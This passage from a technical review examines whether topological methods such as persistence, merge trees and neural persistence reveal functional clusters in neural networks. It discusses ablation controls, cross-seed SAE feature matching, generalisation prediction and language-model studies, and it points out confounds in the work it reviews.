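A cluster might contain ten neurons that all fire on photographs of cows. They may be near-copies, so the network would do as well with one of them. Five may detect cows and five grass, with the two sets correlated only because most of the cows stand on grass. Or the later layers may give all ten almost no weight, as with the watermark neurons described earlier. The distances between the neurons could be the same in all three cases, so a barcode or merge tree can't distinguish them.

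### Removing a cluster and measuring the loss

The most direct test is ablation. The analyst removes the cluster, runs held-out inputs through the rest of the network and compares the outputs with those of the intact network. She has to remove the whole cluster at once because its neurons may duplicate one another. If a later neuron fires whenever any of three duplicates does, only removing all three will silence it. Ablation can still miss the importance of a cluster if neurons elsewhere in the network can do the same job.

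The replacement value also matters. Zero is a normal activation for a neuron that outputs zero on most inputs. But a neuron that usually outputs about 5 may never output zero, so setting it to zero may make later layers fail because the value is unusual, even if they don't depend on the information the neuron carries. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average, or with its activation on another random input, reduces this problem.

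A drop in accuracy means little by itself, because removing any thirty neurons may do some harm. The analyst therefore repeats the ablation with many random sets of neurons. Each set should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the cluster, because removing neurons does more harm in some layers than in others. It should also match the cluster's activity, because removing neurons that fire often and strongly changes the next layer's input more than removing quiet ones. For each neuron in the cluster, she can pick a random one from the same layer whose activation has a similar average and variance. If removing any of 199 such sets lowers accuracy less than removing the cluster does, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

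Replacing correlated neurons with their averages can still cause a larger loss just because the neurons rise and fall together. Suppose a later neuron adds up ten neurons, each with a variance of 1, using equal weights. The variance of their sum is 10 if they are uncorrelated and 91 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9, so replacing all ten typically changes the later neuron's input about three times as much in the correlated case.

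She should therefore also check whether the loss is concentrated in particular classes. In a network with ten equally common classes, a five-point drop in accuracy could come from a five-point drop in every class or a 50-point drop in one. The uneven loss is better evidence that the cluster does a particular job, especially if few of the random sets produce a similar pattern. She can choose the worst-hit class on half of the inputs and measure its loss on the other half, so that she doesn't pick a class that did badly by chance.

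Researchers have run tests of this kind on clusters from other graph methods. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. They divided the graph by spectral clustering, which finds groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Trained networks divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

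In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) tested what such groups do. They used spectral clustering to form some groups from weights and others from correlations between activations, then compared removing a group with removing random neurons from the same layer. They measured the overall loss of accuracy and how unevenly that loss was spread across classes. Even groups formed from weights alone tended to be more important and more specialised than random ones. This is encouraging for clustering in general, but spectral clustering doesn't measure how long a group persists, and the random neurons may be less active than those in the group.

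*Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability* (Golechha et al., 2025) reports that the clusters in ordinary trained networks were highly entangled. Golechha and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training to discourage connections between clusters. In a network trained without such a penalty, removing one cluster will probably disturb others.

### Removing the same feature from two dictionaries

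The seed studies described earlier matched SAE features mainly by direction. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features also have the same effect when removed. The experiments used two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted a feature's contribution from one layer, ran the later layers, and recorded the change δ in the network's output. Doing the same with the feature's match in an SAE from another seed gave a second change, δ′. The output error is

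ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over a set of images. It is 0 if the two removals have the same effect and 1 if removing the match has no effect. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | All pairs that passed | Strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
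| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

A strong match has a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. No weaker match passed, but between 11% and 41% of the strong matches also failed, so counting shared features can overstate how many have the same effect.

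The geometry partly explains this. Let c be the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the two features' activations, and r the ratio of the second feature's overall activation to the first's. At the layer where the removal takes place, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

This error is at least 1 − c²ρ². When c is 0.7, it is therefore at least 0.51, even if the two features fire in perfect proportion (ρ = 1). An error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least about 0.87, so a cutoff of 0.7 is far too low to guarantee that two removals have the same effect.

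The controls make chance an unlikely explanation for the pairs that passed. When Li shuffled the matches among trained features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Li also tested a copy of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but swapped the rules for when features fire. Each feature then had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

Comparing the two features' contributions at the layer was a good shortcut. It gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each test, and at layer 6 it added about 1% as much computing time as running the later layers. But one pair had an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, and this disagreement persisted on new images, so an analyst who cares about the final effect still has to measure it.

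The low pass rate at layer 6 may be due to the SAEs as much as to the network. On average, 552 of their features were active at each position in an image, compared with 76 in the SAEs with the highest pass rate. All the SAEs were also trained on only 4,000 images per network.

An analyst could apply the same test to whole clusters, and a cluster may pass even if its members fail. In an earlier example, two SAEs each had three features that spanned the same space in different directions. Suppose each feature fires in proportion to how far an input points in its direction, and doesn't fire if the input points away. Suppose also that the inputs are equally strong and equally divided among the first SAE's three directions. Removing one feature from the first SAE and its match from the second then gives an error of 1 at the layer, the same as removing nothing from the second SAE. Removing all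 three features from each SAE gives an error of only 0.11.

### Neural persistence and the variance of the weights

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, used persistence to assess a whole network from its weights alone. For each pair of neighbouring layers, their measure treats the neurons in both layers as points and gives each link the strength |w|/w_max, where w is the link's weight and w_max is the largest absolute weight in the network.

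Links enter from strongest to weakest, and every component is born at 1. A merge at strength s therefore ends a bar of length 1 − s. The neural persistence is

NP = (Σ(1 − s)^p)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over the links of the maximum spanning tree. To compare layers of different sizes, Rieck and colleagues divide this by the largest value it could have, which is (s_max − s_min)(n − 1)^(1/p) for n neurons. They then average the results over the network.

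For example, suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D, with strengths of 1 for A–C, 0.8 for B–D, 0.3 for A–D and 0.1 for B–C. The tree uses the first three links. With p = 2, the neural persistence is √(0² + 0.2² + 0.7²), or 0.73. Dividing this by 0.9 × √3 gives 0.47.

Rieck and colleagues trained one-layer networks on handwritten digits and compared them with random weights and failed training runs, using 100 of each. The measure's values for the successfully trained networks were clearly different from those for all the others. In deeper networks, the measure reflected the benefits of dropout and batch normalisation. Using it to decide when to stop training gave accuracies comparable to those of the usual method, without the extra validation data that method needs.

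*Addressing Caveats of Neural Persistence with Deep Graph Persistence* (Girrbach et al., 2023) showed, through theory and experiments, that neural persistence depends mainly on the variance of the weights and on whether the large weights are concentrated in particular places. In the later layers of deep networks, the paper found no relevant concentration, so neural persistence was roughly equivalent to the variance of the weights.

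The four-neuron example shows that the arrangement of the weights can have no effect on the result. Its four links form a ring, and the maximum spanning tree of a ring leaves out only the weakest link. We can therefore rearrange the four strengths in any way and still get 0.73. The arrangement can matter in larger layers, but most neurons there have so many links that the tree can connect them through a strong one.

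Girrbach and colleagues proposed a fix called deep graph persistence. It uses one filtration for the whole network, so the result depends on paths through several layers. It also standardises the weights to reduce the effect of their variance. These changes address both problems they identified, but the result still describes the whole network and doesn't identify any cluster.

### Predicting how well a network generalises

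Correlations between activations provide better evidence of a link between persistence and performance. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* tries to predict a network's accuracy on training data minus its accuracy on test data, without using the test data. It takes 20 samples of 3,000 neurons from each network, favouring neurons with the highest activation on some input. It then computes H0 and H1 for each sample under the distance 1 − |ρ|, reduces the diagrams to a few numbers, and fits a linear formula to half of the networks.

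The table shows how well the formula predicted the gap in the other half, compared with the three winning methods from a 2020 competition. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average gap, and negative for worse ones.

| Method | 96 networks trained on colour photographs | 54 networks trained on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.56 | 0.93 |
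| Interpex (consistency of internal representations) | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize (performance on altered images) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn (graphs of internal representations) | 0.45 | 0.72 |

Persistence came second both times. Its scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers tried eleven sets of numbers with H0, H1 or both and chose whichever scored best on the held-out networks.

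The averages and standard deviations of the births and deaths gave the best predictions, while the lengths of the ten longest bars predicted poorly. The researchers conclude that points near the diagonal, which analysts often discard as noise, are useful here. The useful information was spread over the whole diagram, so the result doesn't support the idea that long-lived structures matter most.

The networks also differed in depth, which strongly influences the gap, and their diagrams grouped by depth. Among networks of the same depth, those with later and more uniform deaths still tended to generalise better. But the researchers compared persistence only with the competition methods, so we don't know how much it improves predictions based on depth or on the average correlation between neurons.

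*Decorrelating neurons using persistence* changed the correlations during training by adding a term that rewards later H0 deaths, which lowers the correlations along the minimum spanning tree. One version of the term used the sum of the deaths, and the other used their average and also penalised their spread. On 11 networks, the experiments compared both versions with a penalty on all the correlations, two standard penalties on large weights (L1 and L2), and no penalty. One of the two versions gave the highest accuracy for 10 of the 11 networks.

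For the eight networks trained on colour photographs, accuracy without a penalty averaged 67.9%. The two tree penalties raised it by between 1 and 2 percentage points, and the penalty on all correlations raised it by 0.3 points. Over all 11 networks, the tree penalty that penalised spread was significantly better than the penalty on all correlations (p = 0.036), but the simpler tree penalty wasn't (p = 0.16). Neither tree penalty was significantly better than L2.

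A tree penalty raised one network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 63.6% to 88.3%, but every other penalty raised it to at least 87%. Even a linear classifier usually gets about 92% on these images, so the run without a penalty had probably failed to train properly, which would exaggerate the tree penalty's benefit.

We also can't tell whether the tree itself matters. It includes every neuron's strongest correlation, and penalizing only those correlations might have worked just as well. Still, the improvement from weakening some strong correlations fits the idea that tight clusters are partly redundant, and suggests that a cluster's tightness is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

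### Whether topology gets simpler with depth

Studies have found different changes in topology as networks sort their inputs, although we might expect a consistent change if topology tracked what a network does. Naitzat and colleagues found that components and holes disappear from layer to layer, while Wheeler and colleagues found that complexity can rise. In Naitzat and colleagues' networks, which had near-perfect accuracy, the numbers of components and holes fell faster when the network replaced negative activations with zero than when it used a smooth activation function. This simplification occurred over many layers in deep networks but mostly at the end in shallow ones.

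Wheeler and colleagues summarised each layer with persistence landscapes, which turn each bar into a triangle half as high as the bar is long. They also found that complexity often increased during training.

The two findings about depth can both be right because the studies measure complexity differently. If a layer doubles all the distances between inputs, the cloud keeps the same number of holes, but every triangle in the landscape becomes twice as high. A landscape can therefore grow just because a layer spreads its points out, unless the researcher rescales the layers first.

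A network also doesn't need simple topology to classify well. If its last layer arranges two classes as separate rings, side by side, a straight line can separate them even though each ring still has a hole. Conversely, a network that sends every input to the same point has the simplest possible topology but can't tell the classes apart.

### Fine-tuning and ambiguous questions in language models

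Two recent studies of language models connect persistence with behaviour. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. They represented each prompt as a point, using the activations at its last token, and measured how far the H1 diagram of these points moved between successive checkpoints. For 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, significantly more of the movement occurred in the first third of training than would be expected if the checkpoints were in random order.

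Malhotra and colleagues compared topology with simpler statistics: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between its points. These showed the same early burst, so persistence wasn't necessary to detect it. But they soon returned to their baselines, while the H1 measure stayed higher. The researchers take this as a sign of continuing change that the simpler statistics miss.

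Noise could also partly explain this. A cloud of normally distributed random points, matched in size and dimension, had about 238 loops. If many of the loops in the real data are also accidental, small changes in activations can shift many short bars, and the Wasserstein distance combines these shifts. Comparing two samples of prompts from the same checkpoint would indicate how much movement sampling alone causes.

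The H0 results support the same conclusion. Malhotra and colleagues calculated the entropy of the H0 bars, which is highest when all the bars are equally long. High-dimensional noise produces bars of nearly equal length. Each sample had 160 points and therefore 159 finite bars, so the maximum entropy was ln 159, or 5.07. The random cloud scored about 5.07, and the fine-tuned models scored close to that.

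The connection with behaviour is also uncertain. Three of the models kept refusing about 2% to 3% of harmful requests while their diagrams changed. The researchers conclude that topology reveals changes that coarse behavioural measures miss, but the result would be the same if the topological changes had no effect on refusals. The H1 measure and the models' output probabilities changed fastest at the same checkpoint in four of nine cases. In the other five, the output probabilities changed fastest one checkpoint later.

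In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used persistence to detect questions that are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The points are the tokens of a single question, each positioned by its activations in one layer. A simple classifier labels the question from seven numbers that describe its H0 and H1 bars. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the categories and then over eight models.

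| Method | Clear or ambiguous | Nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Seven topological numbers | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Seven selected neurons | 75.5% | 36.6% |
| Best prompting method | 54.1% | 35.8% |

None of these rivals is a simpler statistic of the same points, such as the number of tokens or the average distance between them. The number of tokens is a particular concern because it can change one of the seven numbers, the share of the total H0 length in the five longest bars. If all the bars are equally long, this share is 5/9 for a question with ten tokens and 5/19 for one with twenty.

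The scores based on the topological numbers were also nearly the same for every model on the two-way task, between 78.0% and 79.3%, while the scores for the selected neurons ranged from 66.5% to 83.6%. That would make sense if the topological numbers mostly reflected the wording of the question and depended little on how each model processes it.

Jiang and colleagues also steered two of the models. For each new question, they found training questions with similar topological numbers, including some where the model had pointed out the problem and others where it had simply answered. They subtracted the average activation for the second group from the average for the first, then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it read and answered the new question.

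They tested this on questions that the models had originally handled badly. GPT-4.1 rated an average of 51% of the responses acceptable across the two models and two datasets, compared with 27% for a rival method.

This shows that changing the activations changes the answers. But topology only determined which examples to use, and the intervention didn't target a loop or a cluster. The rival method also used the same direction for every question and changed only seven neurons, so the two methods differed in several ways. Comparing the results with those of the same intervention using examples chosen at random, or by question length, would better test whether topology helps.

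### Finding structure that nobody thought to measure

The best defence of topological methods is that the right simple statistic is often obvious only in hindsight. Until someone thinks of that statistic, researchers can't compare persistence with it. Persistence covers many scales at once, and researchers can use it without guessing in advance what kind of group or loop they will find.

The merge tree can also detect differences that statistics such as the average distance miss. The six neurons in the earlier example had six distances between 0.10 and 0.22, all within the groups ABC and DEF, along with one distance of 0.60 and eight of 0.70. Suppose we assign the six short distances to the pairs among A, B, C and D, and the other nine to the pairs that include E or F. The list of distances is the same as before, so its average, its spread and any other statistic computed from it alone are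 unchanged. But the merge tree now shows one group of four and two isolated neurons instead of two groups of three.

This is a good reason to use persistence for exploration, but its results may still have a simpler explanation. Neural persistence distinguished trained networks from random ones, but Girrbach and colleagues later traced most of what it measures to the variance of the weights. An equivalent check for neuron clusters would test whether a cluster's lifetime predicts the damage from removing it better than its size, activity and average correlation do. None of these studies made that comparison.
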